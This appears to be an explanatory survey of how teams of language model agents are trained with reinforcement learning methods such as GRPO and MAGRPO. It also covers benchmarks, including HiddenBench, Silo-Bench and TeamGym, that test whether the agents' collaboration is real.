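# Training language model agents to work as a team, and testing whether the teamwork is real

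## Language model agents, reinforcement learning and teams

Multi-agent training of language models means adjusting the weights of several models, or several copies of one model, so that they do better on a shared task. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the models attempt the task, a program scores the result, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A team might divide a proof into lemmas, search a codebase for flaws, or combine facts that are split among its members. Most of the research dates from late 2024 onwards, and by autumn 2026 companies were running teams of a thousand or more agents. A team can succeed without its members helping one another much, so a correct answer is not enough to show that the teamwork is real.

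### Agents and environments

A language model reads text and writes more, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A language model *agent* works in repeated steps instead of stopping after one answer. It writes something, a program acts on it, and the agent continues from the result, which it receives as new text. Each agent has its own context (the text it can currently read) and usually some tools. Tools are commands, such as "run this code" or "open this file", that the agent issues by writing them in a set format.

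An agent's environment is everything that responds to it. In an interactive environment, unlike in a quiz, actions affect later steps. For example, a wrong edit to a shared file changes what every later step has to work with. The agent also has to find information, because the prompt doesn't contain all of it.

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, built a small environment that has all of these parts. Each agent explores its own copy of a maze of rooms. Every junction has three doors leading deeper, and one of the deepest rooms is the exit. Agents have four tools, which let them move to a neighbouring room, get a description of the room they are in, send messages and read messages. They never see one another's reasoning or tool results, so an agent that finds a dead end can only tell its teammates by sending a message, which they must then read.

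An agent's *policy* is the rule that turns what it has seen into its next output. For a language model, the policy is the weights. The weights give probabilities for possible outputs, so the same agent can write different things in the same position. A *rollout* is one complete recorded attempt at a task by an agent or a team, including every step and message.

When several agents share one policy, they differ only in their contexts. Agents with similar contexts behave similarly, so adding more agents does not by itself divide the work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 30 agents running on one model came online together to build a game. Eighteen of them created a branch (a separate line of edits to the code) with exactly the same name.

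### Learning from a group of attempts

It is hard to tell from a raw score alone whether to encourage the behaviour that earned it, because half marks may be excellent on a hard problem but poor on an easy one. Reinforcement learning therefore uses the *advantage*, which is how much better an attempt scored than comparable attempts. Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used algorithm, trains a second network to predict the score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops that network and instead has the model attempt the same problem several times, then compares the scores.

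Suppose that four attempts at a problem score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5. Every score lies exactly 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. GRPO computes

advantage = (score − mean) / standard deviation,

which gives +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the first and fourth attempts and lowers the probability of those in the second and third. The model makes fresh attempts with its new weights, and the cycle repeats.

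The formula gives rare successes a large weight. If only one attempt in four succeeds, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all four attempts score the same, every advantage is zero (implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero), and the model learns nothing from the problem, whether it was too easy or too hard.

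GRPO also reinforces every token in a successful attempt equally, including those spent on a wrong turn. Over many groups of attempts, the effects on steps that appear equally often in successes and failures should roughly cancel out. This is less reassuring with a team, because training may reward a member that contributed nothing to the success. In a survey of the field, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) nonetheless found that GRPO is the default in most of the multi-agent papers covered, largely because it is simple.

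### A formal description of a team

The standard model of agents that share a goal but observe different things is the *decentralized partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. "Decentralized" means that each agent picks its own actions, and "partially observable" means that no agent sees the whole situation. In a Markov decision process, the next situation depends only on the current one, the actions taken in it, and chance. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) write the Dec-POMDP for language models as seven items, ⟨I, S, {Oᵢ}, {Aᵢ}, R, T, H⟩, in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The maze contains an example of each item.

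| Symbol | Meaning | In the maze |
|---|---|---|
| I | the set of agents, 1 to n | the copies of the model that are searching |
| S | the possible states of the whole situation | every agent's position and history, all unread messages, the tokens each agent has left |
| Oᵢ | what agent i can observe | its own room and doors, and the messages it has read |
| Aᵢ | what agent i can do | write text, including moves and messages |
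| R | the joint reward | one score for the team, which requires at least one agent to reach the exit |
| T | how actions change the state | a move changes the mover's room; a message joins the recipient's queue |
| H | the horizon, or limit on length | finite, because each agent has a fixed allowance of tokens |

Agent i keeps a history hᵢ of what it has observed and done, and its policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) gives the probability of each action aᵢ given that history. The aim is to find the set of policies, one per agent, that maximizes the expected total reward

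E[R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1})],

where sₜ is the state at turn t and aₜ the actions of all the agents at that turn.

The reward R has no agent subscript because the whole team shares it, so no member can gain at another's expense. The difficulty comes from the history, which has a subscript because each agent must act on only what it has seen, including whatever its teammates chose to tell it. If every agent could freely see everything, the team could behave as a single agent writing in several places at once.

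A Dec-POMDP does not fit language model agents perfectly. It fixes the set of agents in advance, but in some systems a lead agent creates helpers during the task. Zhang extends the definition to let the set of agents change over time. It is also unclear what should count as one action. Treating each token as an action makes episodes very long, with uninformative rewards along the way. Liu and colleagues treat a whole response as one action, which shortens the episode but leaves an enormous number of possible actions. They consider the best choice an open question.

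During training, the algorithm can use more information than any one agent sees, including the full state, every member's output and the final score. After training, each agent must act on its own history alone. Researchers call this *centralized training with decentralized execution*.

In older multi-agent research, centralised training often relies on a critic, a network that sees the joint state and every agent's actions and estimates how well the team is doing. Liu and colleagues argue that critics scale badly when observations and actions are long passages of text. They keep training centralised but replace the critic with a comparison of the joint scores from several attempts by the whole team. Training each agent separately scales more easily, but it ignores information that the trainer already has. Each agent's teammates also keep changing their behaviour as they learn, so learning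 is not guaranteed to converge.

### Prompted teams and trained teams

A developer can build a team of agents without any of this machinery. They can take a finished model, write one prompt for a planner and another for a reviewer, and connect the two in a fixed workflow, all without changing the model's weights. Many teams worked this way in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives the example of Claude Research, a product in which several instances of Anthropic's model Claude look things up in parallel. Anthropic used prompts to specify roles, such as a subagent for citations, and how many subagents to start. The system beat a single agent by 90.2% on the company's internal research test.

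It also used 3.75 times as many tokens. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that multi-agent set-ups typically use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. Some of the benefit of a prompted team therefore comes simply from more computation, though Epoch AI adds that a single agent would struggle to use that many tokens well in one context.

Liu and colleagues argue that prompts have only a weak influence on agents' behaviour and often fail to keep them in their roles. Anthropic's game-building tests suggest the same. One prompt told the agents to form teams, a second named the kinds of team to form, and a third made one agent the chief executive, but the choice of prompt made little difference, and the games were bad under all three. The choice of model had much more effect on how the agents worked together. In swarms of 80, agents running on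 two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code and left most of them unmerged. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged far more, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got their changes merged.

In a trained team, working together changes the agents' weights. The agents attempt tasks jointly and receive a score for the joint result, and training uses that score to make their actions, including their messages, more or less likely. Trained teams usually still have a prompt. The prompt that Jha and colleagues wrote explains the tools and gives general advice on collaborating, but assigns no roles. Giving each agent its own reward falls somewhere in between. Liu and colleagues criticize this approach because someone has to design a reward for each role by hand without setting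 the agents against one another.

Almost all the work on trained teams that Zhang collected dates from the eighteen months to May 2026. MALT, a method that trains models for specialized roles, appeared in December 2024. MAPoRL, ReMA and MARFT followed between February and April 2025, and Liu and colleagues published MAGRPO that August. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot then used the idea in a product, training an orchestrator for its model Kimi K2.5. The orchestrator is an agent that splits up a task and hands out the pieces, and it could start as many as 100 sub-agents. Small experiments are now cheap too. Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026) gives a recipe that takes about five hours on two high-end graphics processors and costs roughly $50.

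Most experiments with openly described training are tiny by commercial standards. Liu and colleagues trained pairs of models with 1.7 billion parameters on their writing tasks, and Jha and colleagues trained teams of four using models no larger than that. Companies often don't disclose how they trained the big commercial systems. Zhang could not establish from public material whether OpenAI or Anthropic had trained the models in their coding products, Codex and Claude Code, to coordinate.

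### The large teams of 2026

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The agents proved that the equations describing fluid flow can break down in finite time, even when the flow starts out smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) puts the group that found the proof at "on the order of 10,000 concurrent agents", and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also gives 10,000. Jha and colleagues write of tens of thousands, perhaps counting groups that did not find the proof. The proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages, or about one message per 48,000 tokens.

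OpenAI reported no run of the same size in which the agents could not communicate, so its account doesn't show how much of the success came from teamwork and how much from a very strong model, a vast number of attempts and some well-timed human steering. People at OpenAI gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, and moved agents over from other problems when this one began to look promising. They also gave the agents a solution that a team of nearly 100 agents had just found to a related problem, and passed the most useful insights from each group to others, including the group that succeeded. Partway through, they switched to a further-trained model.

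Anthropic's example from November involved much less steering. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes how one lead agent and 999 helpers wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. No researcher directed the agents, which claimed tasks and left notes in a shared database. Anthropic's first such proof, in September, had taken dozens of agents 11 days, with a researcher in charge and a platform built for the purpose. Early attempts in that project had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively.

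This is better evidence of coordination, because a computer accepts a formal proof only if its pieces fit together. But it does not measure how much the coordination helped. The new team also ran on a newer model and started with 47 lemmas that the earlier project had proved, and either could explain some of its speed relative to September.

A large team's success does not by itself show that its members coordinated. Jha and colleagues point out that a swarm can look better merely because it runs more agents, each of which is another chance to succeed. A similar problem arose when Anthropic set 45 agents with a shared forum to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The swarm found 266 flaws, while agents working independently found 21. But the swarm used 27 million tokens against 6.5 million, and about half of the flaws it found were outside the core directories that the independent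 agents were told to search. Within those directories, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The swarm's members did divide some of the work, building their own tools and specializing in particular kinds of flaw. But much of the difference in results came from having more tokens and the freedom to search elsewhere, and Anthropic could have given both to agents that did not communicate.

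## What counts as collaboration, and which tasks require it

Someone who writes that a team of agents "collaborates" could mean any of five things:

- The team does better than one agent.
- The team does better than the same number of agents working independently.
- Messages between the agents cause the improvement.
- Every member contributes to the result.
- The skill survives a change of partner or task.

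Each of these can be true while another is false, as a few invented cases show.

### How the five claims come apart

Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of solving each puzzle in a set. If four copies attempt every puzzle without communicating, at least one will succeed about 76% of the time. This "team" easily beats one agent, although its members don't help one another. A tougher comparison is *best-of-N*, in which N independent attempts count as a success if any one succeeds. The amount of computation matters too. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) found that single agents could match or beat teams on questions whose answers depend on several linked facts, once both had the same number of thinking tokens.

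A team can beat best-of-N even if its messages don't help. For example, suppose three agents are searching a maze with three branches, one of which contains the exit, and each agent has time to search one branch. If they choose at random, at least one finds the exit about 70% of the time (1 − (2/3)³). If training has taught agent 1 to take the first branch, agent 2 the second and agent 3 the third, one of them finds it every time. They have divided the work perfectly, but they would do just as well without their messaging tool.

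Now suppose a team has one strong agent that gets 80% of problems right and three weak agents that get 10% each, and one of the weak agents has to submit the team's answer. With messaging, that agent copies the strong one and the team scores 80%, compared with 10% without messaging. Messaging therefore adds 70 points, but the strong agent would have done just as well alone, and two of its teammates contribute nothing. Best-of-4 with the same agents would do slightly better than the team, at about 85%, if their errors were independent.

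Agents can also collaborate without doing equal shares of the work or the talking. Suppose four agents searching a maze elect a leader, which never explores but reads everyone's reports and tells the others where to go next. Counting moves and messages would show that the leader behaves differently from the others, but not whether it helps. A better test is to remove the leader and see whether the other three start searching the same rooms. Jha and colleagues designed their training so that a leader could emerge if it helped, without requiring one.

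Finally, two agents that trained together might learn to write "blue" to mean "this branch is a dead end". They could satisfy the first four claims and still be useless to a new partner. Conversely, an agent that ignores all messages and solves everything itself will score the same with any partner, so a stable score after a change of partner is only meaningful if the agents were collaborating to begin with.

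### Tasks that require exchange and tasks that only permit it

*A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning* (Zhang and Kambhampati, 2014) defines a planning problem as requiring cooperation if the agents can solve it together but none can solve it alone. For example, delivering a package to an address in another city may take a plane to fly it there and a truck to carry it from the airport. Identical agents can also need each other. If two packages at the same depot must go to different destinations, each reached by a one-way road from the depot, a single truck can deliver only one because it cannot drive back. When one agent could do the whole job, extra agents only save time or resources.

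Those definitions depend on what each agent can do. Copies of a language model usually have the same abilities, so researchers create a need for cooperation by dividing information among them. In one of Jha and colleagues' two tasks, each agent receives a private number from 1 to 99, and the team succeeds if any agent submits the full list in ascending order. Sorting a few numbers is easy, but no agent can do it without hearing from all the others. In their other task, the maze of rooms, any agent could find the exit by itself, and messages only reduce repeated searching.

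The two kinds of task behave very differently as teams grow. Take the number task first, with N agents. Let q be the probability that one transfer succeeds, meaning that the sender sends its number, and the recipient reads it and records it correctly. If transfers succeed independently, a given agent receives all N − 1 missing numbers with probability q^(N−1). The team needs at least one such agent. The chance that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, and there are N possible recipients, so

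P(pooling succeeds) ≤ min(1, N q^(N−1)).

For independent search, let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so

P(search succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

With q = 0.7 and p = 0.3, the formulas give:

| | 4 agents | 16 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given agent gets every number, q^(N−1) | 0.34 | 0.005 |
| Upper bound on pooling, min(1, N q^(N−1)) | 1 | 0.08 |
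| Independent search, 1 − (1 − p)^N | 0.76 | 0.997 |

The bound of 1 for four agents is uninformative. If every transfer between every pair is independent, the exact probability of pooling is 1 − (1 − q^(N−1))^N, or about 0.81 for four agents and 0.07 for sixteen. Transfers would have to be about 93% reliable to give each of sixteen agents the same chance that each of four had.

A fixed q probably makes large teams look better than they are. If every agent broadcasts once, a team of four receives 12 messages in total and a team of sixteen receives 240, and these messages take up space in the agents' contexts. Depending on which teammates have reported, an agent can face 8 situations in a team of four and 32,768 in a team of sixteen. A policy therefore has to learn a general rule, such as waiting until the agent has heard from as many different senders as there are teammates.

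The search formula can also overestimate success, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes and because some problems are harder than others. For example, if half the problems are impossible and an agent solves each of the others 60% of the time, its average success rate is 30%. The formula then gives a 76% success rate for best-of-4, but the actual rate is only 49%. Running the independent attempts is safer than calculating their success rate from an average.

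The choice of task affects which claims an experiment can support. On the number task, agents that cannot communicate could succeed only by guessing, so beating best-of-N means little, but success is strong evidence that information passed between the agents. In the maze, best-of-N is a strong baseline. With the numbers above, a communicating team can improve on it by at most 24 points with four agents and 0.3 points with sixteen. Experiments testing for a benefit from communication should therefore use a team size and difficulty at which independent search still often fails.

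### Four rules for a clean test

If agents fail at a task that divides information between them, the cause might be bad teamwork or a hard puzzle. To tell these apart, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, set four rules for tasks: one agent can solve the task when it has all the information, neither agent's part of the information is enough on its own, a program grades the answer, and the agents can express the same content in several ways. Their measure is the score of one agent with all the information minus the score of two copies that each have half.

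Three of the rules come from *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025), in which two agents had copies of the same small maze with different cells hidden. Together the copies showed the whole maze, and the agents had to agree on each move.

If one agent cannot reliably solve the whole task, the difference between solo and pair scores is hard to interpret. If a single agent scores 20% and a pair scores 18%, both usually fail, but the small gap might look like almost perfect teamwork. Davidson and colleagues chose six-by-six mazes because most models could solve them alone. They also tested single agents with both partial maps, since a model might struggle to merge two maps even when it doesn't have to communicate.

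A puzzle split between two agents must be impossible to solve from either part alone. Otherwise, one agent can ignore its partner and solve the puzzle. The pair then matches the score of a single agent, and collaborating appears not to hurt performance.

The reason to grade by program is that a language model grader could be biased. If it were lenient towards long, confident discussions, it would inflate every team's score, and running more attempts wouldn't correct that. Sun and colleagues give a slightly different reason. They object that a grader with some randomness adds noise, though noise averages out over enough attempts. In both studies, a language model extracts the answer from the conversation and a program scores it. For routes, Sun and colleagues' program tries sixteen coordinate schemes so that an unusual notation doesn't count as a mistake.

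The last rule makes agents establish what they mean. In one of Davidson and colleagues' mazes, a copy of Grok-3 gave coordinates as row and column without saying so, while its partner used column and row. The mismatch was not obvious because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), look the same either way. If there were only one natural format, an agent could paste in its half of the map and leave its partner to solve the maze as if alone. This rule seems less essential than the others. Dropping it removes a test of mutual understanding, but a task can still require every agent to communicate, as the number task does despite leaving little room for misunderstanding.

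Tests built this way mainly measure how much a team loses when its information is divided, because an ideal agent with all the information could do anything the pair could do. These tests are poorly suited to showing that a team can beat one agent. They also leave out jobs too big for one agent, which are a major reason for building large teams.

### Hidden profiles

Each agent in the split maze can see that it lacks something, but people in a meeting often can't tell when they do. Social psychologists study this with *hidden-profile* tasks, in which everyone shares some facts that favour a wrong answer, while the facts that reveal the right one are scattered among the members. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that groups spent much more of their discussion on facts that everyone already knew than on facts that only one member had. These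 groups were also less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, turned the idea into HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks for language models. In one, four agents must choose where to evacuate people. All of them know that West City has hotels with supplies and lies across a bridge, that East Town has shelter and volunteers and lies beyond a tunnel, and that North Hill has a school without much privacy and a mudslide on its walking trails. Each also knows one thing that the others don't:

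- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which people can still reach by the driveway. No single private fact is enough to determine the answer, and nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

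Li and colleagues wrote three tasks by hand and adapted five from studies of people. GPT-4.1 generated another 200 candidates, and they kept 57. A task qualified only if GPT-4.1 agents got it right at least 80% of the time with all the facts, and at most 20% of the time with only their own facts and no discussion. This filter enforces two of the four rules, that one agent with all the facts can solve the task and that no agent's share of the facts is enough. But the same model wrote and filtered most of the tasks, so they may reflect weaknesses particular to GPT-4.1.

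Across 15 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, teams averaged 30.1% accuracy after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents given all the facts. The shared facts are misleading enough that, on the three handwritten tasks, GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly only 0.8% of the time before discussion, when guessing among the three towns would give about 33%. Discussion raised their accuracy to 23.3%. Human groups improved from 12.5% to 38.5% on the same tasks, still below the 60.4% that people reached with full information.

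The agents' main problem was failing to share the facts they had. When Li and colleagues made every agent disclose everything in the first round, accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Merely telling GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information worked less well, reaching 46.7% on the handwritten tasks. A two-stage procedure worked better than this instruction. Each agent first shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong, and only later summarized the evidence and voted. GPT-4.1 then reached 80% on the 18 tasks, although nobody had told the agents that their information differed.

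Larger groups gained less from discussion, which added 35 points with three agents but under one point with seven. The pooling formula predicts this trend, though there were only five tasks at each group size above four, and groups of six did better than groups of five.

### Silo-Bench and TeamGym

HiddenBench requires agents to share only a few facts. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 30 computing tasks that require different patterns of exchange, with the data split evenly among 2 to 100 agents. In ten tasks, such as finding the largest number, one agent only has to collect a short result from each of the others. In another ten, agents mostly need information from their neighbours. For example, to compute running totals along a list, each agent needs the total from the one before it. In the hardest ten, which include sorting all the data, any agent's answer may depend on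 any other agent's data. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three models tested, solved 62% of the tasks in the first group, 35% in the second and 12% in the third, averaged over team sizes.

A Silo-Bench team succeeds only if every agent submits the correct answer, a much stricter requirement than the number task's. If four agents each send their data directly to the other three, all twelve transfers have to work, and with q = 0.7 the chance of that is about 1%. If one agent collects everything and sends back the answer, only six transfers have to work, and the chance rises to about 12%. Appointing a leader can therefore be a sensible response to the task. When 20 DeepSeek agents looked for the largest number, they sent nearly all their messages to a single agent, although they hadn't been told to appoint a leader. On the hardest tasks, a leader made things worse because it had to take in too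 much data.

Some failures were plainly due to poor coordination. For example, one agent in a team of 100 submitted its answer after contacting only 28 of the others. Liu and colleagues also argue that agents often gather the information but fail to combine it. Part of their evidence is that DeepSeek scored 88% for partial correctness on the easiest tasks but only 62% for success. On those tasks, however, the partial score is the share of agents whose answers were close enough to correct, so a few agents with wrong answers in otherwise successful teams could produce much of the gap.

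The control gives a single agent all the data. For small teams, comparing the team with this agent isolates the effect of coordination well. On the hardest tasks, with two agents' worth of data, GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 80% of the time alone and 41% as a pair. With a hundred agents' worth, it succeeded 10% of the time alone and 0% as a team. At that size the task is too big for the single agent as well, so we can learn little about teamwork from the comparison.

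Both benchmarks can also test whether a skill transfers to new tasks. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained models on a simple task with a table of ratings, then tested them on HiddenBench, Silo-Bench and the tasks from Sun and colleagues, none of which had been used in training.

In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used problems closer to office work, drawn from contracts, company filings, medical papers and software. For each problem, they identified a set of facts that together support the answer and are all needed. For example, calculating payroll tax in one problem requires knowing that a worker called George received $5,012. Across eight models and 12 collections of documents, the success rate fell by 22.9 percentage points when the facts were divided among a team instead of given to one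 model. It fell by another 19.9 points when team members had to find their facts in the source documents.

TeamGym meets the conditions for a clean test less strictly than the puzzles do. A problem qualified if GPT-5.5, given all the facts, solved it at least once in repeated attempts, and a language model grades some of the answers. But its experiments help show whether training improves the agents' conversation or their final decision. After training a small model on finance problems, Park and colleagues swapped conversations and final decisions between the trained and untrained versions. Untrained deciders scored 50.0% with untrained conversations and 56.6% with trained ones. Using the trained model for the final decision instead made almost no difference, so the improvement came from the conversation, which included choosing the agent that would decide.

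Taking part was a poor measure of contributing. In another experiment, training on one set of contracts taught a coordinator to consult everyone. When it was tested on 26 problems about merger agreements, which it had not seen in training, the number of problems in which every participant spoke rose from 20 to all 26, but the average score rose only from 5.1% to 5.6%.

Some agents lowered their team's success rate. In a set of tax problems, Park and colleagues included agents that held none of the necessary facts. Teams succeeded about 70% of the time when these agents had no documents to read, but only 21% when they had some. Deleting these agents' messages, while leaving everyone else's unchanged, brought the success rate back to 69%.

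## Training with one reward for the whole team

Most of the models in these benchmarks had no training in working together. The simplest way to train a team is to score its joint result and give every member that score. GRPO needs only small changes to train this way, at least when each agent writes a single response.

### From one response to a team attempt

To train a team with GRPO, a developer's program:

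1. gives each agent its own prompt for the same problem;
2. has the whole team attempt the problem several times from the start;
3. gives each attempt one score for the joint result;
4. subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score to get that attempt's advantage;
5. applies that advantage to the tokens that every member wrote in the attempt.

Even with one reward for the whole team, training adjusts each agent's output given only what that agent had seen. If the agents share a policy, all the adjustments change the same weights.

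Suppose one agent writes a helper function, another writes the main program that uses it, and the code passes its tests only if both parts are good. Four attempts might go like this:

| Attempt | Helper function | Main program | Team score | Advantage for both agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | good | 1 | +0.75 |
| 2 | good | bad | 0 | −0.25 |
| 3 | bad | good | 0 | −0.25 |
| 4 | bad | bad | 0 | −0.25 |

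In attempt 2, training discourages a good helper function because the main program was bad. On average, though, good helper functions have an advantage of (0.75 − 0.25)/2 = +0.25, compared with −0.25 for bad ones. The averages are the same for good and bad main programs. Both agents therefore improve, even though the score doesn't measure their work separately.

Training with one reward for the whole team relies on all the agents doing good work in the same attempt often enough. If ten agents each do their part correctly half the time, only one attempt in 1,024 succeeds on average. A group of four attempts will then almost always score four zeros, and the agents learn nothing from it.

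### MAGRPO on writing and code

Liu and colleagues built their MAGRPO algorithm on this idea. If the team works over several turns, the score for turn t is the total reward from that turn to the end, Rₜ = rₜ + … + r_{H−1}, because an action cannot affect rewards that came before it. With G attempts in a group, the advantage of attempt g is

Aₜ(g) = Rₜ(g) − [Rₜ(1) + … + Rₜ(G)] / G,

and training adjusts agent i's weights to increase

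(1/G) × Σ_g Aₜ(g) × log πᵢ(what agent i wrote in attempt g | what it had seen).

Unlike standard GRPO, MAGRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a group of nearly equal scores has little effect on the weights. It also drops the usual limit on how far one update can change a model's outputs.

In the writing tasks, two Qwen3-1.7B models worked in parallel without seeing each other's text. For Reddit posts, one wrote a short summary and the other a longer one. For scientific abstracts, they wrote two halves of an introduction. A program scored three features of the result:

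- Structure: for the summaries, the second text earned full marks if it was 1.6 to 3.2 times as long as the first and had at least twice as many different words.
- Style: the two texts had to share some vocabulary, up to a low cap.
- Coherence: the agents earned more for using transition words of more kinds, such as words that introduce a contrast or an example.

The trained pair scored 94.5% on summaries and 93.1% on introductions. The best of three ways of connecting an untrained pair scored 23.2% and 87.7%, and a single untrained 4-billion-parameter model scored 36.7% and 44.9%. These gains look less impressive because the scoring program never compared a summary with the post, so a fluent summary of something else could have earned full marks. The program also gave higher scores when the second text was about twice as long as the first, which an untrained model has no way to know.

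Liu and colleagues had not trained a solo agent on the writing tasks. A follow-up, *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), made that comparison. With GRPO training, the larger solo model scored 91.7% and 91.0%, against 93.5% and 93.1% for the MAGRPO pair. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from training on the scoring rules, which a solo agent could also learn. The team's main advantage was speed. Its members wrote at the same time, so it produced summaries in 1.8 seconds instead of 4.1, with about the same total number of tokens.

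The coding experiments are more informative because programs have to pass tests. Two Qwen2.5-Coder-3B models wrote a helper function and a main function, again without communicating. The reward had four levels, and the agents could earn each one only after meeting the requirements of those before it. They had to define the functions properly, write valid Python and pass tests. Finally, they earned a bonus if the main function called the helper, and more if it did something substantial besides. Liu and colleagues used HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and CoopHumanEval, their own selection of problems that divide naturally into parts. The solo agent was a 7-billion-parameter model, roughly the size of the pair. The share of tests passed was:

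| | HumanEval | CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Solo agent, untrained | 64.8% | 63.4% |
| Solo agent, trained | 65.6% | 66.7% |
| Pair working in parallel, untrained | 42.5% | 40.1% |
| Pair in sequence (main agent sees the helper), untrained | 56.4% | 55.2% |
| Pair, trained, one turn | 61.6% | 71.2% |
| Pair, trained, two turns with outside feedback | 68.4% | 75.0% |

Training improved the pair, by 19 to 31 points in the one-turn version. With one turn each, the trained pair scored 4 points lower than a trained solo agent on HumanEval and 4.5 points higher on the problems chosen to suit teams. The two-turn pair scored higher on both, but it received error reports or suggestions after its first try, and the solo agent didn't. This feedback probably matters a good deal, because when Liu and colleagues let the pair revise without any, the second turn was about as good as the first.

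When both sides got ten attempts, the trained solo agent solved 84.6% of HumanEval problems and 83.7% of CoopHumanEval problems at least once, compared with 71.0% and 81.2% for the one-turn pair. None of these comparisons holds the number of tokens equal between the two sides.

Earning the cooperation bonus is weak evidence that the agents cooperate. After training, the main agent often called the helper and also wrote its own complete solution, in case the helper crashed. This makes the code more robust, but the helper may be contributing nothing. The follow-up study added a penalty for calling the helper and then discarding its answer.

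### Why attempts stop being comparable

GRPO compares attempts fairly only if they start from the same prompt. This is easy to arrange for one response, but much harder once agents reply to each other.

When a coder and a tester revise their work over several turns, the coder's second-turn prompt contains its first program, the tester's test and the result of running that test on the program, all of which differ between attempts. One attempt might start its second turn with a nearly correct program and score 0.9 after a careless revision, while another might start with a hopeless program and score 0.5 after an excellent revision. Comparing the two scores would encourage the careless revision. If training instead compares only responses to identical prompts, each second-turn response is in a group of its own, so its score equals the group average and its advantage is zero.

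Roles cause a similar problem when agents receive different rewards. If the coder usually scores about 0.8 and the tester about 0.3, their combined average is 0.55. Measured against that average, most of the coder's outputs look good and most of the tester's look bad, whatever their quality. *Dr. MAS* (2026) shows that this mismatch can cause spikes in the size of training updates, and fixes it by comparing each agent's rewards with that agent's own average.

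*Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) goes further with AT-GRPO, which groups responses by both agent and turn. Whenever an agent has to act, it writes four candidate responses to the same prompt. The program scores all four and computes their advantages within that group. It then continues from the best candidate, which becomes part of the next agent's prompt.

With two agents, four turns and four candidates, AT-GRPO needs only 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 responses because it continues from one candidate, whereas following up every joint candidate would take 680. But to choose that candidate, the program has to judge each response before the task is over. Zhao and colleagues prove that picking the candidate with the best immediate score is optimal, but only by assuming that a higher score now never means worse prospects later. This assumption can fail in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes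 onto targets, where putting one box on its target can block the way for another. The agents also train with the best of four messages from their teammate, whereas in use they get the first one it writes.

AT-GRPO gives each agent the team's score plus a score for its own job, so only part of the reward is shared. The coder's own score depends mostly on how many reference tests its program passes, and the tester's on whether a known correct solution passes its tests.

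### What AT-GRPO achieved

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Each team had two members. For puzzles, one wrote Python code to find a solution, and the other checked the output and chose the moves. For mathematics, one reasoned in words and the other wrote code. These are the success rates for the larger model:

| Task | Solo, untrained | Solo, trained | Team, untrained | Team, ordinary GRPO | Team, AT-GRPO, shared policy | Team, AT-GRPO, separate policies |
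|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku (4×4) | 48.0 | 54.0 | 72.0 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.0 |
| Sokoban (6×6) | 9.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 | 30.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Plan-Path (route across a grid) | 12.0 | 47.0 | 71.0 | 96.0 | 93.0 | 96.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 22.8 | 25.7 | 28.0 | 24.2 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| APPS (code) | 30.2 | 37.0 | 44.4 | 40.2 | 45.8 | 46.5 |
| CodeContests (code) | 15.8 | 12.1 | 17.6 | 10.3 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
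| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 18.3 | 18.3 | 36.6 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
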